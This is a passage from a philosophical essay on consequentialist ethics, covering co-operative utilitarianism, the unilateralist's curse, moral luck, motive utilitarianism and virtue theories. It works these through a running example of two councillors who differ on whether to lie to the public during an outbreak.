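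The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought, about a similar case, that rational people of goodwill who knew this about each other would choose the better pattern. Regan agrees that what Whiff and Poof should do is in some sense obvious, but points out that act-utilitarianism doesn't make it obvious. If Poof fails to see it and doesn't push, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff shouldn't push either.

The two agents also can't rely on their positions being exactly alike. Regan changes the numbers so that the world is worth 3 if both push, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If they act alike, the best they can do is both push, but they would do better if one of them held back.

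Regan judges the acts by what the other agent does, which Whiff can't know when he chooses. If Whiff thinks, in the original case, that Poof will push with probability r, then pushing is worth 10r and not pushing is worth 6(1 − r), so he should push if r is above 3/8. If each agent thinks the other's probability of pushing is below 3/8, neither pushes, and each finds he was right about the other. They already know everything about the buttons, so more evidence about them wouldn't help.

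Regan's remedy is co-operative utilitarianism, on which each agent should identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, then do their own part in the group's best plan, given how everyone else behaves. If Whiff and Poof recognise each other as co-operators, the best plan is for both to push. If Poof isn't a co-operator and won't push, Whiff is the only member of the group, and his best plan is not to push. Regan argues that the agents who satisfy this theory, however many they are, always produce the best result open to them as a group. He also offers a proof that no theory of the form "do the act which ..." can guarantee this.

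The proposal then depends on identifying the co-operators. The economist Roy Harrod had made a similar proposal, which the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed as circular or self-contradictory. It can seem circular because whether Whiff counts as a co-operator may depend on whether Poof does, and the other way round. Regan devotes two chapters to showing that the idea is logically sound, but says he is mainly concerned with theory, not practice. In practice, two people who can talk can usually identify each other as co-operators. If Whiff promises to push, Poof has little reason to suspect a trick, because Whiff would lose as much as Poof by deceiving him.

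A large group of strangers has more trouble coordinating. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, the philosopher Max Khan Hayward describes Henry, a graduate who wants above all to make the world better. Henry first considers political reform. An organisation that advises altruists agrees that the reforms would be very valuable, but says they need many people's efforts and probably won't get them. It recommends that he earn a lot of money and give it to effective charities. Henry accepts this until he realises that many equally able and well-meaning graduates have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the reforms would have had a good chance. The prediction that too few people would take part was correct partly because people like Henry believed it. Hayward calls this the altruist's dilemma.

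Hayward compares Henry's choice to the game Hi-Lo, which has the same structure as Whiff and Poof's. Two agents get 20 units if both choose the first option, 10 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent with no idea what the other will do might treat each choice as equally likely, which makes the first option worth 10 on average and the second 5. Both agents then choose the first and get the best result. But the same reasoning leads Henry away from the best result. Suppose there are 100 graduates and the reforms need 80 of them to choose politics. If Henry treats each of the other 99 as equally likely to choose politics or charity, the chance that at least 79 choose politics is less than one in a billion. He therefore gives to charity, and so does everyone who reasons the same way.

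Henry might instead ask what he and his peers should do together, and then do his part. Some game theorists call this team reasoning. Hayward adapts the idea, claiming that each agent has "team reasons" to play their part in the best outcome the group could bring about. But following team reasons is only for the best if enough others do too. If Henry goes into politics and few others do, he has wasted money that a charity could have used. So he faces the original problem again when he chooses which kind of reasoning to use.

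Hayward concludes that utilitarians have two kinds of moral reason, team reasons and act-utilitarian reasons, which respond to what others will predictably do, and that neither kind is more basic. The two can coincide where people have established habits of co-operation. If Henry can count on his peers to take part in politics, joining them is both best for the group and the best thing he can do as an individual. Hayward therefore gives social norms a larger role than act-utilitarians usually do. He thinks that even pure altruists need norms, backed by organisation, a sense of solidarity and some sanctions, although people commonly see norms as a way of restraining selfishness.

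The dilemma can also turn altruists against each other. Critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, complain that it favours charity and neglects political change. Defenders reply that if political change were the most effective option, supporting it would already follow from the movement's principles. If Hayward is right, the two sides could share the same values and evidence and still both have reasonable arguments. They would also be competing for the same recruits, since every graduate who chooses charity makes reform a little less likely to succeed.

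### When one agent can act alone

Henry can't achieve reform without the others. Sometimes the trouble is that anyone can act without the others. Suppose that each of n agents has the power to take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and that the step would in fact do harm. All of them care only about the common good. Each judges the step independently, and has a probability q of wrongly concluding that it would help. The probability that all of them hold back is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

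1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 0.1, a single agent takes the harmful step 10% of the time. With five agents, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty, it is about 88%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. In their model, each agent's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error, equally likely to be too low or too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one agent has about a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and there is about an even chance that at least one agent in a group of four will think so. The group's average estimate becomes more accurate as the group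 grows. But one agent is enough to take the step, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group. The agent who goes ahead is therefore likely to be the one who overestimated the step's value most, even though all the agents want the same thing.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

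The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can stop something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If each of five council members has a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good plan, somebody blocks it 41% of the time. So the curse can produce Boris's kind of opposition as easily as Ana's.

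The figure of 41% depends on the errors being independent. If all five agents have read the same misleading report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the probability will be closer to 10%. The figure also depends on each agent acting on their own judgment without treating the others' inaction as evidence. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that fully rational agents would correct for this, as careful bidders do when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value. In a version of their model where such agents act only if their estimate exceeds a threshold, the best threshold rises from 0 for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

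A simpler case shows how the correction works. Suppose that the step is as likely to be good as harmful, that both errors are equally bad, and that each of five agents judges it correctly 90% of the time. An agent who thinks it good should notice that her choice makes a difference only if the other four hold back. If they act on their own judgments, they will all hold back only if all four think the step harmful. With four judgments against and one in favour, the odds are 9³, or 729, to 1 that it is harmful, so she should hold back.

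But if every agent reasons like this, nobody acts, whatever they think of the step. The others' inaction then reveals nothing about their judgments, and her own judgment is again 90% reliable. The consistent solution is for each agent who judges the step good to take it only some of the time, in this case almost exactly half. At that frequency, an agent who would be acting alone is as likely to be right as wrong, so she has no reason to change her policy.

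| How the five agents decide | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgment | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each corrects for acting alone | 23% | 5% |
| They take a majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

So the reply is correct that rational agents do better, but they don't escape the problem. They take fewer harmful steps but miss more good ones, because each still knows only her own judgment. Voting is much more accurate in this example because it combines all five judgments. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that people could usually carry out the correction, which requires them to estimate how many others could act and how reliable everyone is.

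They therefore propose a "principle of conformity". People who act for the common good in such situations should become less ready to act alone, or to block others alone, enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everybody did the same. They might share their evidence or correct their estimates as above. Or they might keep their own opinions but defer to the group in what they do ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though people are unlikely to adopt it. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a vote or, if nobody can hold one, to imagine how it would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. At a conference the following year, scientists agreed on guidelines for continuing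 it.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a set of secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in arguing that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, but that it could still do harm where such deference has weakened.

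Both sides could be right about different cases. In the example above, voting is better than letting each agent act on her own judgment unless missing a good step is at least about 47 times as bad as taking a harmful one. Some discoveries and disclosures may be that valuable. But voting works so well in the example only because the voters' errors are independent, and Ellsberg's colleagues all worked within the same system of secrecy. If they shared a bias against disclosure, a vote among them would have reflected it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote, real or imagined, could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the documents published.

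## Judging the opponents by their results

Ana and Boris both want lives saved, so each might accept that the better agent is the one whose conduct saves more lives. Stated generally, the premise is that the better agent is the one whose conduct leaves the world better. This is harder to apply than it sounds, because conduct can leave the world better by accident. We can also judge a single act, a motive or a whole character by its results, and the answers may differ.

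### What happened and what they could expect

Suppose the council's evidence supported Boris's estimate of 0.2 for the probability that the disease was airborne, and Ana reached 0.6 only because she skimmed the reports. One city adopts her closure, a similar city adopts his voluntary plan, and the disease proves to be airborne. Her reckless closure saves 1,000 lives and his plan saves 300. On the evidence at the time, the expected numbers were 40 for the closure and 300 for the voluntary plan.

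According to actual consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on its actual consequences, so Ana acted rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difficulty with this view using the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, but add that she isn't to blame, because she meant well and couldn't have foreseen the crash. They can separate the act from the blame in the same way for Ana, and say that she did the right thing but deserves criticism for how she chose it. Her result would then not make her the better agent.

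In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published what has become the standard case against guiding decisions by actual results. It has the same structure as an earlier example of Regan's. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, sets out a version by Michael Zimmerman, in which a doctor called Jill has to treat a patient's minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs, and her evidence gives these values and probabilities:

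| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40), certain | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0), certain | 0 | 0 |

Drug A would cure the patient and drug C would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to give drug B, although she knows it will not have the best result. In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Heydari Fard (2018) quotes Jackson's explanation that people can only be guided by something they are in some way aware of, and the best result may be hidden from them.

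Suppose a colleague gives drug A on a hunch and cures the patient. The patient has good reason to be glad, but no reason to choose this doctor next time, because the same sort of hunch would be worth −25 on average, while Jill's choice would be worth 40. Ana is like the colleague. If one outbreak in five is airborne, as the evidence suggests, then over five outbreaks she saves 1,000 people once and loses 200 four times, for a net total of 200 saved, while Boris saves 1,500.

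Zimmerman concludes that people ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value, and that this is the only "ought" a conscientious person is asking about. Smith objects with the case of another doctor, Harry, who is treating a tremor and has no idea how probable any of the outcomes are. A reliable senior colleague has told him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. But at worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot if Harry did nothing, while she might lose the use of a hand with either of the available treatments. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious doctor would do nothing, knowing that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard. If so, the argument that refuted actual consequentialism would refute Zimmerman's view as well. Smith concludes that this kind of argument can't establish any single account of what people ought to do.

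We can therefore use both standards for different purposes. Ana's plan served the shared value better, but Boris made the wiser choice. If "better" means better in effect on this one occasion, Ana was the better agent, even though she used worse means and her plan had worse prospects. But that would be an odd reason to prefer her as a decision-maker.

"Expected" can mean foreseen, foreseeable or likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family who eat rotten meat. Bob feeds it to his children because he isn't paying attention and doesn't notice the rot. His wife Carol notices the rot but serves the meat anyway, hoping that nobody will fall ill. Their son Don, who knows too little to realize that rotten meat is dangerous, gives some to his sister. If an act is wrong only when the agent foresees the harm, then only Carol acts wrongly. If the agent only needs to have been able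 to foresee the harm, Bob does too. If the harm only needs to have been likely, all three do.

Ana resembles Bob. By her own estimate of 0.6, the closure would save 520 people, so her choice is as acceptable as Boris's if we judge each agent by what they actually believed. Boris's choice is better if we judge them by the evidence available to them. Heydari Fard reads Jackson as using the agent's actual beliefs, and objects that someone can meet his standard and still deserve blame. Ana seems to be an example, since she could have read the reports properly.

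### Luck

People nevertheless judge one another by results that nobody controlled. Nagel (1976) discusses this habit in *Moral luck*. Suppose two otherwise conscientious drivers have both forgotten to have their brakes checked. Both cars fail to stop, but only one has a child in its path. Most of us would condemn that driver more severely, although the two were equally careless. Yet most of us also believe that people are answerable only for what they can control. Nagel uses the term "moral luck" for cases in which we still judge someone for something that depended heavily on factors beyond their control.

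Williams's example is a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams holds that our judgement of him will depend on whether he succeeds. A defender of Ana might likewise claim that 1,000 living people justify her closure afterwards, even though nothing justified it beforehand. But Gauguin's success would show that he had the talent he was gambling on, while the way a virus spreads isn't a fact about Ana. Someone who counts Gauguin's paintings in his favour could therefore reasonably refuse to count the virus's behaviour in hers.

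Judging people only by what they want and intend may not remove luck from the judgment. In *Moral luck*, Nagel points out that a man who became a concentration camp officer could have lived without hurting anyone if Germany had never fallen under Nazi rule. Heydari Fard argues that outside influences also shape people's desires, so a theory based on good desires instead of good results has a problem of "desire-luck". Both points make it doubtful that any judgment of people can be free of luck, but that doesn't mean we have to count every kind. In Ana's case we know what the evidence supported, so we can set aside the luck of how the disease spread and compare the two choices.

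An act keeps having results, so a ranking based on actual results is never final. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) gives the example of someone who saves a drowning infant who grows up to be another Hitler. There may have been a real case. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, quotes a story from Passau that Hitler fell into the icy river there in 1894 while playing tag, and that the son of his family's landlord pulled him out. If we ranked agents by actual results, the rescuer would be one of the worst people who ever lived. Ana's rank would be just as insecure, because one of the thousand people she saved might start a war. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics reports that most consequentialists judge acts by what the agent could know and foresee.

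### When to reward results

Tomasik, who wants moral judgments to reduce suffering, asks which kind of judgment has better effects. He answers that this depends on how often people face the same choice and how much they already know about it.

One of his examples is Mariko, whose family fishes for a living. She can't stop them, so she offers to kill the fish quickly by destroying the brain, and spares them a slow death by suffocation. She succeeds 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% she misses, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. Tomasik gives suffocation a value of 0, a quick death 1 and a botched one −1. If others praise or blame Mariko after each fish in proportion to the result, her experience of the method will average

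0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

This is above 0, so she will keep using it. Nobody has to ask what she intended or expected. With enough repetitions, and praise that accurately reflects the good done, people learn the best policy from being judged by results.

Judging opponents by their results fails when there are few repetitions. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that the people who brought about the Cuban Missile Crisis aren't excused merely because no nuclear war followed. Nobody could run the crisis a hundred times to find out how dangerous it was. Results also mislead when the odds are already known. Suppose a fair coin toss condemns one more chicken to a factory farm on heads and spares two on tails. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so a run of heads is no reason to stop. Someone who reacted to each result might stop anyway, especially since people tend to feel losses more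 strongly than gains. Tomasik compares this with pay. Many people would take a certain $90,000 over a salary anywhere between $50,000 and $150,000, although the gamble pays $100,000 on average. An employer who paid only for results might therefore discourage risks worth taking.

Judging by expected value also has a weakness, because people can cheat by adjusting their beliefs until the option they already prefer seems best. Tomasik says that we don't usually count this as good intentions. He recommends judging by a mixture of results and expected value, with more weight on expected value when there are few trials, failure would be disastrous, or good prior information exists. The council's decision meets all three conditions.

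Results can still help an observer judge who reads evidence better. Suppose an observer hasn't seen the council's reports and thinks it equally likely that Ana or Boris read them correctly. Ana put the probability that the disease was airborne at 0.6, and Boris put it at 0.2, so once it proves airborne, the observer should think the odds are 3 to 1 that Ana read the reports correctly. If it had not been airborne, the odds would have been 2 to 1 for Boris. An observer who has read the reports and knows that they supported 0.2 learns nothing more about either agent from the outcome. A good result can therefore make the agent who used worse means look safer to trust to people who haven't checked how she reached her decision.

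### When the shared value is bad

So far, success at the shared aim has been good for the world. Consider two governors who both want, for its own sake, to destroy a minority of 10,000 people. The quiet governor works through registers and night trains. Few outsiders notice, and he kills 8,000. The openly brutal governor orders massacres in the market square. If these provoke a revolt, the rebels stop him after 2,000 deaths, and if they don't, he kills all 10,000. With r as the probability of a revolt, the expected number of deaths under the brutal governor is

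2,000r + 10,000(1 − r) = 10,000 − 8,000r.

This is less than 8,000 when r is above 1/4. Then the governor who uses more shocking means leaves the world better off in expectation as well as in luckier cases, because he serves the shared value less effectively.

This is a case where the agent who acts worse is better, but only in effect. The brutal governor wants the same deaths as his colleague, and the good part of the result comes about through other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which someone gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on them unforeseeably reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people would say that her voluntary act, not the gift, caused his death. By similar reasoning, the rebels saved the surviving 8,000, and the governor merely failed to kill them. People who had to live under one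 of the two governors might well choose the brutal one, but they would be trusting him to fail.

A familiar argument about political leaders has the same basis: voters should care above all whether a leader shares their values, because effectiveness is a threat in a leader who doesn't. This is true only when the leader's goals oppose the voters' goals. A leader who cares mostly about opera houses may waste some money, but being good at building them doesn't make the leader dangerous. With that restriction the argument seems sound, because if a leader's success makes things worse, so does anything that makes success more likely, including intelligence, patience and accurate beliefs.

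False beliefs can make even a leader with good values harmful. An able politician who wants only to protect the environment might close nuclear power stations and increase pollution. Evidence might correct that mistake, as it did for the environmentalist Stewart Brand, who opposed nuclear power until his research changed his mind. But better evidence would make the quiet governor more dangerous. So whether we should want the more competent of two opponents to win depends on whether the value they share is good, and we can't learn that from their results unless we already have a way to judge results.

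### Useful motives and wrong acts

Perhaps we should judge agents by the results of their motives, which last longer than any one choice, rather than by single acts. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) examines the theory that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. He contrasts this theory with act utilitarianism and shows that the most useful motives can lead to wrong acts.

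His example is Jack, an art lover who visits the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, so he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a room. By the time he reaches the carvings on the choir screen he is enjoying himself less, and he would be happier on balance if he left. He knows this but pays little attention, because he cares more about seeing everything than about maximising happiness. By act-utilitarian standards he is wrong to stay. But if he had wanted to get the most good out of every hour, he would probably have enjoyed the whole day less.

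Suppose his enthusiasm adds 50 units of happiness to the day and overstaying takes away 10. His motive then produces 40 more units than a calculating one, which would have led him to go home on time. This doesn't make it right to stay at the choir screen, because the 50 units come from his enthusiasm, not from the time he spends there.

Adams then compares Martha, who cares only about maximising utility and does the right act as often as she can, with Mary, who has always had other enthusiasms. Martha sees that she and her friends would be happier if she had such enthusiasms too, but she tries to acquire some and fails. Mary's motives have done more good overall, largely because of her enthusiasms. A motive utilitarian therefore has a reason to say that Mary has lived better, although Martha's acts were the best she could have done. This is a clearer case than Ana's lucky closure of an agent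 who acts worse but is better, since it doesn't depend on a fluke. But Mary acts worse only in the sense that her acts have worse results, so the case doesn't support lying or using force.

The main objection to judging motives by their usefulness is that bad motives can be useful. Adams mentions an industrialist's greed and a general's bloodthirstiness, which may sometimes predictably do more good than kinder motives would. We still want to call them worse motives. A motive utilitarian might answer by judging a motive by its average usefulness across everyone who has it. But the average depends on how we describe the motive. One man's wish to protect Henry Franklin might also be described as a wish to protect a spouse, a head of government or someone who has betrayed the public's trust, and these have very different averages. Adams doesn't think any purely utilitarian theory of motives is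 correct, though he thinks usefulness must count for something.

He also doubts that anyone can seriously hold both theories at once. If it is often better not even to try to do what act utilitarianism requires, its requirements hardly seem to be moral obligations. Fred Feldman replies in *Utilitarianism, Hedonism, and Desert* (1997) that the two theories are bound to be consistent if we formulate them correctly. McDougal (2022), in *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, offers a different defence. If Jack could have left early with his motives unchanged, then his staying is his own failure and no problem for the theory. If he could have left only by having other motives, we should count the loss of his enthusiasm as an effect of leaving, and that loss outweighs the good that leaving would do. The second claim seems right if a calculating thought would spoil things immediately, for instance by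 upsetting a companion. It is less convincing if Jack has already had his happy morning, because leaving can no longer take that away.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, accepts that the conflict is real and concludes that a person can act immorally without being immoral. Clare, a consequentialist, can either give her own child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She benefits her child because she loves him, though she believes that she is acting wrongly. But parents' love does a great deal of good, so it would be wrong for her to make herself lose it. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing.

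Parfit then supposes that Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die. Her love may now have done more harm than good overall. Clare can still reply that she had no reason to expect such a choice, and that she could not have stopped loving her child in time to save the strangers. It would be better if parental love switched off whenever more lives were at stake, but human love can't be switched off that way.

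Critics object that a theory can't demand the impossible. Clare can't both have the best motives and never act wrongly, so on this theory she is bound to do wrong. Parfit answers that she can always avoid doing anything that deserves blame, and he thinks this is the most plausible part of the idea that "ought" implies "can". A harder objection to answer is that "wrong" means very little if neither blame nor remorse goes with it. Clare answers that she would feel remorse for most other acts that made things worse. A non-consequentialist may deny that saving her child was wrong.

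Parfit rejects the simpler view that an act is right whenever it comes from a disposition the agent ought to have. In his example, a criminal threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit performs an obscene act on film. The criminal will later use the film to blackmail him into helping with minor crimes. Parfit ought to let him make the film, although he knows that he will then help with the crimes to save his career. Suppose the criminal would also kill the children if Parfit gave up his career and so lost his readiness to help. Parfit ought to keep that readiness, but helping with each crime is still wrong, because refusing would only wreck his career.

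Clare values her love, and Mary her enthusiasms, for their own sake, so neither woman shares all her ends with someone who wants only to do the most good. Elena's case is closer to the council's. She has Ana's single value and, like her, puts p at 0.6, though this time the evidence supports that figure. Years ago Elena trained herself never to lie in office, purely because she expected this to save lives, and she can no longer bring herself to lie. Suppose her habit saves 10 lives in each of 99 ordinary emergencies, because the public believes her, and loses 220 in this one, where the lie and the closure would have done better. On balance, the habit has saved 770 lives. By their shared value, Elena acts worse than Ana today but has the better disposition.

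So the strongest argument that the agent who acts worse can be the better one may favour the councillor who refuses to lie. The figures could go the other way, though, and a habit of honesty is probably easier to suspend than a mother's love. Adams leaves open whether the most useful kind of conscience would object to some lies that do the most good.

### Traits that usually do good

In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), the consequentialist philosopher Julia Driver argues that a moral virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good effects. Because the effects must be systematic, a single lucky or unlucky result doesn't decide whether a trait is a virtue. A generous person whose gift happens to pay for a murder still has a virtue. Driver also denies that virtue requires good intentions or even accurate beliefs. She counts modesty as a virtue, for example, although she thinks modest people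 underestimate their own worth.

On Driver's view, Ana's readiness to lie in emergencies is a virtue or a vice depending on whether it regularly does more good than harm. One successful closure would show very little. The verdict depends on how accurate her estimates usually are, how often she mistakes an ordinary problem for an emergency, and whether people still believe her after repeated false alarms. If she does well on all of these, a defender could say that she has the better character even though her means are ordinarily wrong. Her record would also give people some reason to trust her with such decisions, though not to believe what she tells them.

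The main objection is that a trait could become a virtue or a vice without any change in the person who has it. Parfit imagines a Satan who makes people more deceitful and coercive if they believe they must never deceive or coerce anyone. He uses the case to argue that a moral theory may be true even if believing it has bad effects, but a critic of Driver can adapt it. If Satan made kindness always do harm and malice always do good, then on Driver's view kind people would be vicious and malicious people virtuous, whatever they cared about.

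Driver can accept this, since she thinks whether a trait is a virtue depends on the world its holder lives in, and we don't live in Satan's. Her view explains well why we encourage honesty and discourage greed. It explains less well why malice would still repel us if it did some good. And someone who thinks that what a person cares about has worth apart from its results will not accept that Ana's record could settle the matter.

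## Judging the opponents by what they ultimately value

Ana's defender may argue that what an agent ultimately cares about determines how good the agent is, whatever the results. John Stuart Mill allowed for this view in *Utilitarianism*, though his theory otherwise judges by results. He held that an act's motive has nothing to do with its morality but a great deal to do with the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a drowning person does right whether they act from duty or hope to be paid, though we think better of the rescuer who acts from duty.

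J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected that motive surely affects whether a rescue is right. In his example, a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention, and that an act's morality depends entirely on the intention. An intention is what the agent wills to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. The tyrant intends to rescue the man and then torture him, which is a different act from a rescue and far worse than leaving him to drown.

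Unlike Mill's rescuers, who do the same thing whether they act from duty or for pay, Ana and Boris share a motive but do different things, since she intends to deceive the city and he intends to inform it. On Mill's distinction, their acts may differ in morality, but their shared motive gives us no reason to rank either person above the other.

Mill added, however, that a motive matters especially when it indicates "a bent of character" that is likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions. This makes our judgment of the agent depend partly on results again, much as Driver's account of virtue does, and two people who both want to save lives may have very different habits in pursuing that goal. To find out whether caring alone could determine an agent's worth, we need a theory on which caring is good for its own sake.

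### Virtue as caring about the right things

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory comes close to judging people by what they ultimately value, since it holds that good will consists in desiring the right ends for their own sake. Arpaly (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, contrasts it with the older views of Kant, who requires a special motive of duty, and of Aristotle's followers, who require wisdom. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the right intrinsic desires are enough to make someone good, so Arpaly can say that people with terrible views about morality may still be good people.

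Thomas Hurka reaches a similar position through a different argument. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka, 2010), he starts from things that are good in themselves, such as pleasure and knowledge, and adds that loving a good thing for itself is also good. Hating an evil is good too, while loving an evil is itself evil. Combined with consequentialism, this makes an act right if it produces the most good and a motive virtuous if it aims at something good. Right acts and virtuous motives usually go together, but not always. For example, a prosecutor who has good evidence and wants to protect the public may still convict an innocent man. Hurka argues that someone with ideal motives and every relevant true belief would always act rightly, so if someone with ideal motives does wrong, she must have believed something false or not known something true.

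Arpaly gives an example of this kind of error in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*. A mother discourages her daughter from studying abstract subjects because a reputable physician has told her that doing so could permanently damage the girl's reproductive organs. Suppose the girl's aunt doubts the physician and secretly teaches her algebra. Both women value the girl's flourishing for its own sake. The mother really does harm the girl, but if both women love her equally and the mother had no reason to doubt the physician, Arpaly and Hurka should say that neither woman has the better character. They should say the same of Ana and Boris if Ana's 0.6 is an honest estimate.

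So if caring is all that counts, the agent who acts worse can be better only by caring more, or by caring about something else that matters. We saw that choices alone can't show which of two agents with a single value cares more. Another measure might come from Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire, which identifies a desire with a state of the brain's reward system. As Hurka (2014) summarises it in *Many Faces of Virtue*, to desire something is to have that system strengthen the neural connections that produce it. Ana's reward system might respond more strongly to saved lives than Boris's, even if they would always make the same choices given the same evidence. The difference might also show in what they notice and remember. Arpaly observes that someone who badly wants to talk to you is less likely to forget your phone number.

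But this is a doubtful measure of moral worth. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, addictive drugs can stimulate the reward system artificially, so that the desire for them keeps growing. Addicts would then seem to be among the worst agents. Yet we probably think less badly of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts act largely from habit and that their cravings are out of proportion to their desires, but the reviewer finds neither reply convincing. Good desires raise a similar difficulty. If a drug doubled the response of Ana's reward system to saved lives without changing any of her choices, it would be strange to call her twice as good.

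Hurka measures virtue by how well a person's concerns are proportioned to the goods at stake, not by how strong those concerns are. An ideally virtuous person wants a ten times greater pleasure ten times as much, whoever will enjoy it. Small departures from this proportion are only shortfalls from the ideal. Someone who cares 30% more about her own good would take nine units of pleasure for herself over ten for a stranger, but she would give up seven so the stranger could have ten, because 7 × 1.3 is only 9.1. On this view, caring more about one good isn't always an improvement, since it may leave too little concern for other goods.

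Hurka applies the same idea to duties. If lying is wrong in itself, a virtuous person will dislike it for its own sake, though perhaps only mildly. If a white lie would save many lives, this person will be willing to tell it, because their strong desire to save the lives outweighs their slight aversion to lying. Hurka considers complete indifference to lying a vice and compares it to callousness. Neither Ana nor Boris minds lying for its own sake, so by this standard they share the vice, although only Ana lies.

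So the agent who uses worse means can have the better character. Suppose avoiding the council's lie really does matter as much as saving 50 lives, and another councillor, Farah, gives it that weight. She agrees with Ana about the disease, so she scores the closure at 520 and the voluntary plan at 300 + 50 = 350. She therefore tells the lie, and regrets having to. Boris tells the truth only because he puts p below 5/12. Farah and Boris value lives equally, but Farah is better because she also cares properly about honesty, and Boris doesn't.

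### Bennett's three consciences

"What an agent ultimately values" might refer to the principles the agent accepts or to the concerns that actually move the agent. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, shows how far these can diverge. By someone's morality he means the principles that person sincerely accepts, and a bad morality is one whose principles Bennett deeply disapproves of. By sympathy he means any kind of fellow-feeling, as distinct from a judgment about what one ought to do. In all his main cases sympathy conflicts with bad principles, but it can also conflict with good ones, as when a mother has to hand a sick and screaming child to the doctor.

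| | Principles | Sympathies, as Bennett reads them | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huckleberry Finn | Helping a slave to escape is theft | Wide and deep | Lies to protect Jim |
| Heinrich Himmler | Germany must exterminate the Jews | Retained but overruled | Directs the murder of millions |
| Jonathan Edwards | Sinners deserve eternal torment | Little sign of any for the damned | Preaches and writes philosophy |

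Huck is helping Jim escape down the Mississippi when his conscience begins to trouble him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave-hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white. Bennett points out that Huck's reasons all favor turning Jim in. Jim's owner has never harmed Huck, and Jim is planning to steal his own children from a man Huck doesn't even know. Against these reasons Huck has only a feeling that he can't overcome, and he takes it for weakness.

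Himmler, who commanded the SS and the concentration camps, told SS generals that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying together and still remained decent. Bennett takes him to be praising people who keep their sympathies while acting against them. Bennett also accepts the opinion of Himmler's physician, Felix Kersten, that Himmler's stomach convulsions expressed an inner conflict.

Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. He reasoned that God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad and eternal damnation is just. Edwards expected the saved to rejoice when they saw the damned suffer. Bennett calls his morality "worse than Himmler's".

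Bennett is ranking moralities rather than persons, so he isn't claiming that Edwards, a preacher who killed nobody, was a worse man than Himmler. He even worries that he is being unfair to Edwards's many virtues. He doesn't defend the ranking at length, but his reason seems clear. Himmler's principles demanded millions of deaths, while Edwards's approved of unending pain. The people in Bennett's three cases also have different ends. Huck wants to protect his friend, Himmler wanted a racially purified empire, and Edwards wanted sinners to get what he thought they deserved. We therefore can't use Bennett's ranking to decide which of two people with the same end is better.

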